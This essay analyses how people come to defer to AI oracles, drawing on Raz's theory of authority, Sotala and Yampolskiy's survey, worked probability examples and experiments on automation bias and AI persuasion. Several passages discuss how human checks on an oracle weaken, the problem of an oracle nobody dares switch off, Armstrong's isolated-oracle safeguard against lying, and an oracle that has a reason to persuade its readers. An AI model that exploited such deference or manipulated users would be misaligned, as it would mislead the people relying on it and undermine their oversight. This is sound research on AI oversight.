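Advice ordinarily adds one reason to those a person already has. On Raz's account, an authority's directive replaces some of those reasons. It gives her a reason to do as directed and a further reason not to act on her own reasons for or against doing so. Philosophers call this a pre-emptive reason, and its scope can be limited. An employee should do the task her manager assigns even if she thinks another would be more efficient, but she may still refuse if the task is dangerous.

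Raz's theory, as Kirby stresses, is about reasons to act rather than reasons to believe. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that authority over belief can work in a similar way. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60 per cent chance of survival and a computer model puts it at 20. If she treats the model as an adviser, she will settle on a figure in between, but if she treats it as an authority over belief, she will set her own reasoning aside and adopt 20 per cent. In both cases, whether to continue treatment also depends on what the patient wants. A system that settled that question too would have authority over action.

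Under Raz's normal justification thesis, one party normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first party's directives as binding than by trying to weigh those reasons herself. The directives should rest on those same reasons. This helps explain why it can be sensible to let a directive replace one's own reasons. If the model has already allowed for the patient's age, a doctor who lowers its estimate because the patient is 85 counts his age twice. But if she knows that the laboratory mixed up his blood sample, and the model doesn't have that information, setting her own reasons aside means ignoring the best evidence available.

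The test is controversial, and Himma argues in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* that it neither justifies accepting somebody as an authority nor explains when a state is legitimate. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* argues that genuine authority entails that people are accountable for complying with it. Nobody is accountable to an oracle, but if an employer makes its staff justify every departure from the oracle's advice, the oracle's estimates begin to work like orders.

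### Why people may stop checking

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a person who is formally in charge may lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify an oracle's advice. A clerk with 400 claims to settle by evening has no time to check it. A junior doctor may have time but no access to the data behind a score. Someone whose pay depends on closing cases has little motivation, and even a very good engineer may be unable to follow a plan with ten million steps. A new employee who spots a mistake in the advice may assume she is the one who is wrong.

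Any one of these gaps is enough to stop her from checking. An employer can fix some of them with more staff, better access to data and different pay, and training may improve her confidence. These measures do little to close the gap in intelligence, which widens as the oracle improves.

Their first case is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a system for intensive-care units. *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?*, an InformationWeek article by a former employee of the company that sold APACHE, says the system predicted patients' risk of death, their length of stay and the resources needed to keep them alive. Both the organisations that provided care and those that paid for it used the system.

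Sotala and Yampolskiy draw on a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who warned about what could happen as doctors came to trust APACHE. Acting on its recommendations automatically might become common practice, which would make them harder to challenge. Eventually the system might in effect dictate clinical decisions. The step from trust to common practice is the important one. Once all her colleagues follow the software, a doctor who ignores it has to justify what would earlier have counted as using her judgment, even if she is right.

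Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen noted that some robots try to locate hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. Soldiers who have come to trust such a robot could be seen as carrying out its orders. Giving the robot a gun would then only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger.

The robot only indicates that there is a sniper at a certain window, and the order to shoot snipers comes from the soldier's commander. But under such a standing order, whoever controls what the soldier believes also controls what she does. A hospital could create the same arrangement by requiring doctors to withdraw treatment from any patient whose predicted chance of survival is below 2 per cent. An oracle with authority over belief gains authority over action whenever an institution has decided in advance how to act on each answer.

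The soldier's part is just a formality if she never notices anything the robot missed. She is still a safeguard if she has time to look and would hold fire on seeing a child at the window. If she would fire anyway, she only adds delay, and her commanders have little reason to keep her there. For the same reason, people who always obey an oracle also make its release more likely.

### Deferring to a better judge

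Deference need not come from laziness. Take yes-or-no questions on which an oracle is right 95 per cent of the time and a person 80 per cent of the time, and assume that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the average results are:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle right | 760 | 190 |
| Oracle wrong | 40 | 10 |

The person and the oracle disagree on 230 questions, and the oracle is right on 190 of those, or 83 per cent. If she knows nothing else about a question, she should accept the oracle's answer whenever they disagree. She will then make 50 mistakes instead of 200. But nobody will catch any of those 50, even though her own answer was right on 40 of them.

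Her opinion is useful even if she never acts on it. When she agrees with the oracle, its answer is almost 99 per cent likely to be right, compared with 83 per cent when she disagrees. Her employer could send the 230 disagreements to a panel of specialists. If the panel were always right, it would correct 40 of the oracle's 50 errors. Without her opinions, the panel would have to review about 800 randomly chosen cases to correct as many. So although it is rational for her to defer, the organisation has reason to want her to keep thinking about the question. But deferring may well lead her to stop, since it is tiresome to form opinions that never change anything.

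She can also do better than deferring every time, because her 80 per cent is an average and she may know which questions she is good at. On the kind of question she gets right 99 per cent of the time, she has an 84 per cent chance of being right when she and the oracle disagree, so she should keep her own answer.

She would be less useful as a check if either of two assumptions changed. First, difficult cases may mislead both of them. If they were wrong together on 40 questions instead of 10, with the same overall accuracy, she would disagree with only 10 of the oracle's 50 errors. Second, the oracle may improve. If it were right 99.9 per cent of the time and the errors were independent again, they would disagree on about 2,006 of every 10,000 questions, and she would be right on 8. A panel reviewing those disagreements would find about 250 of her mistakes for each of the oracle's, and its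 members might reasonably ask to stop the reviews.

### The official who takes the blame

In the survey's remaining case, an adviser can become an authority without anyone trusting it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucrats often take refuge in procedures that spread responsibility so widely that no one person can be blamed. They suggest that the "provably disinterested judgment of an expert system" could be an even better refuge. Letting officials override the system may not help, because an official would much rather blame the AI for a bad outcome than take personal blame for a failed override.

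Let *p* be the chance, in the official's own estimation, that the oracle is right about a case. Suppose that wrongly following it would cost her 1 unit of trouble and wrongly overriding it would cost her 4. Then

expected cost of following = 1 − p,

expected cost of overriding = 4p.

Overriding the advice is better for her only if 4*p* < 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability she gives to the advice being right. That requires *p* to be below 20 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad for the public, she ought to override whenever *p* is below 50 per cent. When *p* is between 20 and 50 per cent, she will therefore follow advice she believes is probably wrong.

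With the 95 per cent oracle, if both mistakes are equally bad for her, she should override only on questions where she is right more than 95 per cent of the time. With the fourfold penalty, she has to be right more than 98.7 per cent of the time. Having to justify every override in writing discourages her further. If the justification adds half a unit of loss, even when she is right, overriding is worthwhile only when *p* is below 10 per cent. If it adds a full unit, overriding is never worthwhile.

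Teaching this official about the oracle's weaknesses would do little good, since she may know them already. Her employer would have to change how it penalizes her mistakes. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) proposes treating AI systems as part of a bureaucracy's structure, with no moral standing of their own, so that all responsibility stays with people who answer to elected officials. This would rule out blaming the machine, but it would change her decision only if her managers also punished her about as severely for following a wrong answer as for overriding a right one. That may be hard to achieve, because an override is attributed to one person, while following the oracle looks like what everybody else does.

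A manager could also override the oracle too often. If wrongly following it harmed her four times as much as wrongly overriding it, she would override advice she thought was 79 per cent likely to be right.

Snapper's *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care* (2009) develops a model in which the computer itself can be responsible for certain kinds of error. For some medical mistakes, this might be fairer than blaming a doctor who had no way to detect them. But if the model reduced doctors' blame for following a computer and not for overriding one, it would strengthen the incentive to defer to the computer, which worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

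### The objection that deference is just good sense

People rely on doctors, maps and tide tables without checking them, and would be worse off if they didn't. Someone who trusted her own judgment over the 95 per cent oracle's would make 150 more mistakes per 1,000 cases, and in a hospital some of those mistakes would kill people. If following an oracle leads a doctor to better decisions by her own standards, the oracle seems to pass Raz's test as well.

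Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argued that evidence about what computers actually do should play a significant part in deciding what to entrust to them. Intensive care is one place to look for such evidence. Chang, Lee and Jacobs (1989), in *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients*, had two clinicians and the nursing sisters of one unit assess each patient daily as "outcome unknown" or "will die". They compared these assessments with the predictions of a computer model that analysed daily trends in the patients' physiology.

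A fair comparison of human and machine forecasters has to count both false predictions of death and deaths they failed to predict, because a forecaster can avoid false predictions by choosing "outcome unknown" more often. *The ethical appropriateness of using prognostic scoring systems in clinical management* (1994) concludes that using systems such as APACHE is as ethically appropriate as using clinical judgment, which also has limitations.

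Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument requires only that people will follow an oracle's advice even when it is bad, and the case for deferring makes this more likely. The objection succeeds only against the stronger claim that deferring to a machine is always a mistake. The more often an oracle is right, the more reason people have not to check its advice closely, including when it is wrong. It is still disputed whether the errors people miss are worse than the ones the oracle prevents.

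### Errors that everyone shares

People who all follow the same oracle may make fewer mistakes overall, but they will make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have to decide whether a new drug is safe to combine with a common one. If they decide independently and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, about 200 will get it wrong. Patients in those hospitals will do worse than patients elsewhere, and somebody may notice. If all 1,000 follow an oracle that is right 95 per cent of the time, there is a 5 per cent chance that they will all be wrong, with no other hospital to compare them with.

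The oracle still causes only a quarter as many mistakes on average, 50 instead of 200. If harm is proportional to the number of mistakes, the hospitals should use it. But harm can grow faster than that, for instance if all the hospitals suddenly need the same scarce antidote. If it grows with the square of the number of simultaneous mistakes, the average harm is about 40,000 units with independent decisions and 50,000 with the oracle. In an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a shared error might mean that no bank in the world will approve a person's seemingly excellent loan application, and nobody can find out why.

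Using several oracles would help if they made different mistakes. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests asking slightly different oracles the same question while preventing them from communicating, so that a lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one. If two oracles were each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 2.5 questions in 1,000. Oracles trained on the same data would probably share many more errors than that.

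### Accuracy that nobody can measure

The calculations so far take the oracle's accuracy as known, but people can measure it only on questions they can answer themselves. Suppose the oracle's accuracy falls to 70 per cent on questions nobody can check, while an experienced official would be right 75 per cent of the time. She should then trust her own answer when they disagree, because the oracle will be right in only 44 per cent of those cases. But its record on the checkable questions would still be excellent, so she could not learn from that record that she should stop deferring to it.

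Deference can also make an oracle's track record misleading. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, but 10 of them would survive with continued treatment. If doctors keep treating all 100, the model is right 90 times. If they withdraw treatment because of the prediction and all 100 die, it appears to be right every time. The prediction helps make itself true, as a forecast of a bank run can, so the oracle looks most reliable to the people who defer to it most.

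The person's accuracy may also fall if she loses practice. If it drops from 80 to 60 per cent, she will disagree with the 95 per cent oracle on 410 questions in 1,000 and be right on only 30 of them. The oracle is now right in 93 per cent of their disagreements, so deferring looks wiser than before, although the oracle hasn't improved. Her employer would also have to review about 14 disagreements to catch each oracle error, instead of 6. How much skill people lose needs to be measured, but even a modest loss gives her a reason to practise less, which leads to further loss.

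For questions of value there may be no accuracy to measure. A unit might stop treatment when the chance of survival falls below 5 per cent, while a patient's family might want to continue unless it is below 1 per cent. A system that reports a 3 per cent chance leaves them to debate what to do, whereas one that recommends withdrawing treatment settles the disagreement without revealing it. The system's authority could be limited, like that of a manager who can assign tasks but can't order anyone to do something dangerous, so that it replaces people's estimates but not their priorities. Such a limit would be hard to maintain with an oracle that recommends whole plans, because each plan combines estimates with priorities. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore conclude that even a system that only gives advice must be explicitly designed not to advise things that go against human values.

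### When nobody dares to switch it off

People who regret deferring to an oracle can in principle stop using it, but Armstrong warns that it might become so important to the economy or society that "we dare not turn it off, whatever it does". Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that advanced AI systems would become harder and harder to replace as people came to rely on them, even if the systems were no longer subservient.

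Suppose an oracle advises the operators of a country's electricity grid. In its first year, switching it off would do 1 unit of damage, while leaving a dangerously faulty one in use would do 100. The operators should switch it off once they think the chance of a dangerous fault is above 1 per cent. Ten years later, the engineers who knew how to balance the grid without it have retired, so switching it off would do 40 units of damage. The operators should now wait until they think the chance is above 40 per cent. If switching it off would do more than 100 units of damage, they should keep following it even if they were certain it was dangerously faulty.

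They could keep that figure low by training engineers to work without the oracle and having them do so for a week every year. This would cost money and cause some mistakes, and a company that skipped the training would have lower costs than its competitors, at least until something went wrong. The operators would also have to recognise the fault, since they can't be 40 per cent sure of one they have no way of detecting. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a 1970 paper by the statistician I. J. Good on the difficulty of having humans guard machines that may be far more intelligent than they are.

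A country that keeps using the oracle has not necessarily accepted its authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar argument David Hume made about governments. If others carry a man onto a ship against his will, and he can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea, his staying aboard doesn't show that he consents to the captain's authority. The grid operators chose to start using the oracle, so they are not quite in his position, but their successors and most of their customers never had that choice.

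Some philosophers think consent is unnecessary if an authority is needed for something morally urgent, such as keeping order or securing basic justice. Keeping the power on in hospitals might qualify. But the country would need the oracle partly because it had followed the oracle for so long, and it could have kept its engineers with some planning and expense.

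## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Psychologists were measuring how far people defer to machines long before chatbots existed. In a common method, a participant gives a first judgement, sees the machine's advice and then gives a final judgement. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate

weight on advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement).

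Suppose a doctor estimates that a patient has a 60 per cent chance of survival, a model estimates 20 per cent, and the doctor then revises her estimate to 30 per cent. Her weight on advice is (30 − 60) / (20 − 60) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the model, 0.5 that she moved halfway to its estimate, and 1 that she adopted its estimate, treating the model as an authority over her belief.

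The weight doesn't show whether she was right to move toward the advice. A weight of 0.75 may be too low if the model is far more accurate than she is, or much too high if the model lacks a crucial fact. Researchers who want to study mistakes therefore make some of the advice wrong on purpose and count how often people follow it. They also need a group that gets no advice, because some people would have made the same mistake without it.

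### Bias, aversion and appreciation

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of the students an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report a problem, students with the aid missed the problem more often than students with only the instruments. Some also followed the aid's wrong instructions when the instruments contradicted them. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI advice about infectious diseases, Skitka and colleagues suggest that automated cues make people less likely to make the effort to look for other information.

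In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported a tendency they called algorithm aversion. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person.

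Much of the difference depends on whether people have noticed the machine making mistakes. Logg's participants generally had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's had. The students in the flight simulator could have caught the aid's errors, but many didn't check for them. So people may start out fairly trusting and lose trust when they notice an error, though trust also makes them less likely to notice one. The tasks also differed. Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and a person's, whereas studies that measure weight on advice let people compromise between their own estimate and the advice.

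Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The product did not exist, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from an AI.

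### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements. Its three main experiments gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

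In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those with access opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

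The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right, and those whose chatbot was wrong got 31.5 per cent, a loss of 14.3 points. But they opened the chatbot on only 53 per cent of those puzzles. If it made no difference when they left it closed, the loss was about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. So roughly a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would probably have solved the puzzle by themselves.

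The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation helps. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table gives the percentage of puzzles people solved.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 14.3 |
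| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 18.7 |

With pay and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent without them. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so after seeing its errors they were more selective but not put off using it. Wrong advice still lowered their scores by at least as many points as it did for the group without pay and feedback. Pay and feedback made people much better at the puzzles with or without a chatbot, which accounts for most of their higher scores. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

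An unreliable adviser can still help people solve more problems. At the rates in the first experiment, people would solve more puzzles with the chatbot than without it as long as it was wrong less than 64 per cent of the time, because they were poor at the puzzles on their own. For the people who received pay and feedback, the break-even error rate is about 47 per cent. Both figures depend on people following the chatbot just as often whatever its error rate, which is doubtful.

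More worryingly, people with a chatbot in the first experiment were on average 77.0 per cent confident in their answers, compared with 65.3 per cent for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's advice was wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as they received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar effect, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A hospital or ministry that relies on its staff to flag doubtful cases would therefore get fewer warnings if those staff used AI advice.

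Sotala and Yampolskiy list lack of time among the reasons people might stop checking an oracle. Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, gives this little support. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, people followed wrong advice 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent without it. But the limit reduced how often they followed right advice, from 80.3 to 67.4 per cent, perhaps because some ran out of time after opening the chatbot. A fairer test would show the advice from the start and limit only the time for checking it.

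### Doctors who follow bad advice and ignore good advice

The participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments had no special training and little at stake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

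Assessors scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing who had received the errors. The average score was 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six patients, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

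So 20 hours of training did not protect these doctors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Doctors in another trial made the opposite mistake and gave a model's advice too little weight. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the results for the 50 doctors who took part. Those with the model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only conventional resources had 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors using conventional resources, so doctors would have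 done much better if they had deferred to it completely.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot. It compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but a doctor who followed the chatbot only on the rare occasions when it was wrong would leave almost no trace in such a comparison.

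### When the public asks a chatbot for medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the UK without medical training. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, such as a severe sudden headache, and were asked what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

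When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about as often as the control group.

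Bean and colleagues traced the failure to two problems. People often left out important symptoms, and they frequently saw a right answer and didn't use it. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. A typical conversation offered about two possible conditions, and 34 per cent of these suggestions were right. The conditions people finally listed were right 39 per cent of the time, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

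The people using medical chatbots hardly treated them as authorities, yet many of Shaw and Nave's participants copied the puzzle chatbot's answers. The form of the advice probably explains much of the difference. The puzzle chatbot gave one definite answer that people could type into a box, whereas the medical chatbots gave several possibilities during a conversation and left the user to choose among them. If this is right, people may follow an oracle more often when it gives a single recommendation than when it sets out the options, even if it is equally accurate in both cases.

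A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This suggests that when an oracle is more capable than its users, their input may make decisions worse, which gives the oracle's owner a reason to remove people from the process.

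People may still add something despite this average, because the standard is high. The combination has to beat the person or the machine, whichever does better alone, and an employer may not know in advance which that is. Someone who lowers average accuracy may also prevent the occasional disaster, which these experiments were not designed to measure.

### A machine that argues better than experts

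People can also follow a machine's advice because it has persuaded them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further the persuaders moved participants' ratings than the control conversation did.

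| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours, with coaching based on the AI | 9.7 points |
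| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The experts had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had chosen the issues. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It sent about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 factual claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This supports the idea behind low-bandwidth oracles, that shorter answers leave less room for influence. But the restricted AI kept about 70 per cent of its effect, and 50-word messages are still far longer than an answer from a fixed list.

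The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A person who is free to refuse advice is still a weak safeguard if she can't tell true claims from false ones.

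In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Persuasion therefore affected people's actions as well as their stated opinions, though the stakes were small.

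When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These experiments measure how persuasive an AI can be, rather than how much people defer to it. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the AI gained little from any special trust that people place in computers. The AI also had instructions to persuade, which a well-designed oracle would not have. The results are most relevant to an oracle that has acquired a reason to influence its readers, or whose owner has given it one. Such an oracle could be very persuasive even to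 people who don't regard it as an authority, and trust in it might add to the effect.

### Tests of remedies

Having the machine explain its answers, so that people can look for mistakes in its reasoning, has not reliably helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short explanation with every wrong answer, and people still followed most of the wrong answers. Since extra claims tend to persuade people whether or not they are true, a longer explanation could well make people more likely to follow a wrong answer.

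Telling people how far to trust each answer looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Their reasoning scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

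The confidence interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The trial also can't show which part of the package helped. More importantly, the ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so the doctors were deferring to machines about when to distrust another machine. The researchers had inserted the errors, and other models may find those easier to spot than the natural errors that similar models share. A hospital would want to test the traffic light on real mistakes before relying on it.

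Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this along with other ways of forcing people to think, such as making them wait for the advice. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company competing for users has little reason to adopt them.

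Answering first also records an independent opinion that an employer can compare with the oracle's. It helps less when a question is so hard that the person has no useful opinion to record. Every experiment that measures weight on advice has to ask for a first judgement, which is already part of the remedy. The older research may therefore understate how much people defer when they see the machine's answer before thinking about the question, as most chatbot users do.

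### From one session to years of use

A short experiment can show that bad advice causes mistakes, because researchers decide at random who receives it. The trials with doctors and puzzles show that people will follow a machine's wrong advice within an hour, even when nobody requires them to and they have reason to be careful. The trials provide much less evidence about whether the same people would keep deferring for years.

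The experiments leave out several of the supposed causes of lasting authority. No participant had a manager who would blame her for overriding the machine, or colleagues who all followed it, and 75 minutes was too short for anyone to lose a skill. If these factors work as Sotala and Yampolskiy expect, the experiments underestimate how far people would defer to machines at work.

Other differences point the opposite way. People who use one system every day may learn which questions it gets wrong, while participants in experiments are usually new to it. Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective after feedback on just seven puzzles. A doctor treating her own patient also has more reason to be careful than someone reading about a fictitious one. The AI's persuasive effect mostly disappeared within months of a single conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may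 talk to an AI many times, and that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

The error rates are also artificial. In the trial with 44 doctors, the group that received flawed advice assessed 132 cases, half of them with a planted error. If ChatGPT had made a serious mistake in only 1 case in 100, the whole group would have met about one. Researchers plant many errors because they would learn almost nothing from so few. But people who meet an error in every other case have far more chances to become suspicious than users of an established oracle, who might meet one every few months, after a long run of good advice.

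If a machine makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 100 cases, researchers would need about 10,000 cases to observe 100 such mistakes. A large hospital could supply that many, but it couldn't ethically plant errors in the care of real patients. It would also need to record each doctor's judgment before she saw the advice. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether she had deferred to the machine or made the same mistake independently.

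## Deference in medicine, courts, government and everyday use

Outside experiments, the evidence about deference is mostly indirect. It comes from chat records, hospital statistics and mistakes that somebody happened to notice.

### What people ask chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing make up nearly 80 per cent of conversations with the chatbot. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, practical guidance alone accounts for about 29 per cent, and requests for information rose from 14 to 24 per cent in a year. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. At those shares, roughly 1.3 billion of these asked for guidance or information.

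So people went on using ChatGPT largely as an oracle even while OpenAI was giving it tools. But the study doesn't show whether they followed the answers, and much of the guidance they sought was tutoring or workout plans. The study also covers only consumer accounts, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* points out, so it leaves out the business accounts that a hospital or ministry might use.

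### Conversations that hand over judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, comes closer to measuring deference. It used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, and for users who let Claude make moral judgments for them or decisions that depended on their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what users really value or what they did next.

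A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Asking whether to send a message now is a mild case, while handing over many decisions in different parts of one's life is a severe one.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Including moderate cases, at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and below 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

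Some users acted on what they read. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent, that the user had acted against their own values. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

The researchers also looked for users who treated Claude as an authority. A few called it "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions, but most of those who deferred to it treated it as an expert or mentor. Potential harm was more likely to become actual harm when users treated Claude as an authority. The measurement was rough, because the second most common pattern in this group was users demanding that Claude call *them* master, which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

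All these rates are uncertain. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every conversation except the severe ones. Severe cases are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms could greatly inflate the count. If the model wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The rates could also be too low, because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, and somebody who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

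The study also doesn't measure deference itself. A user who follows correct advice about a tax form without checking it has lost nothing by the researchers' definition. They say that deferring is not inherently a problem, and compare it to trusting a doctor. So users could defer a great deal even though the rates are low.

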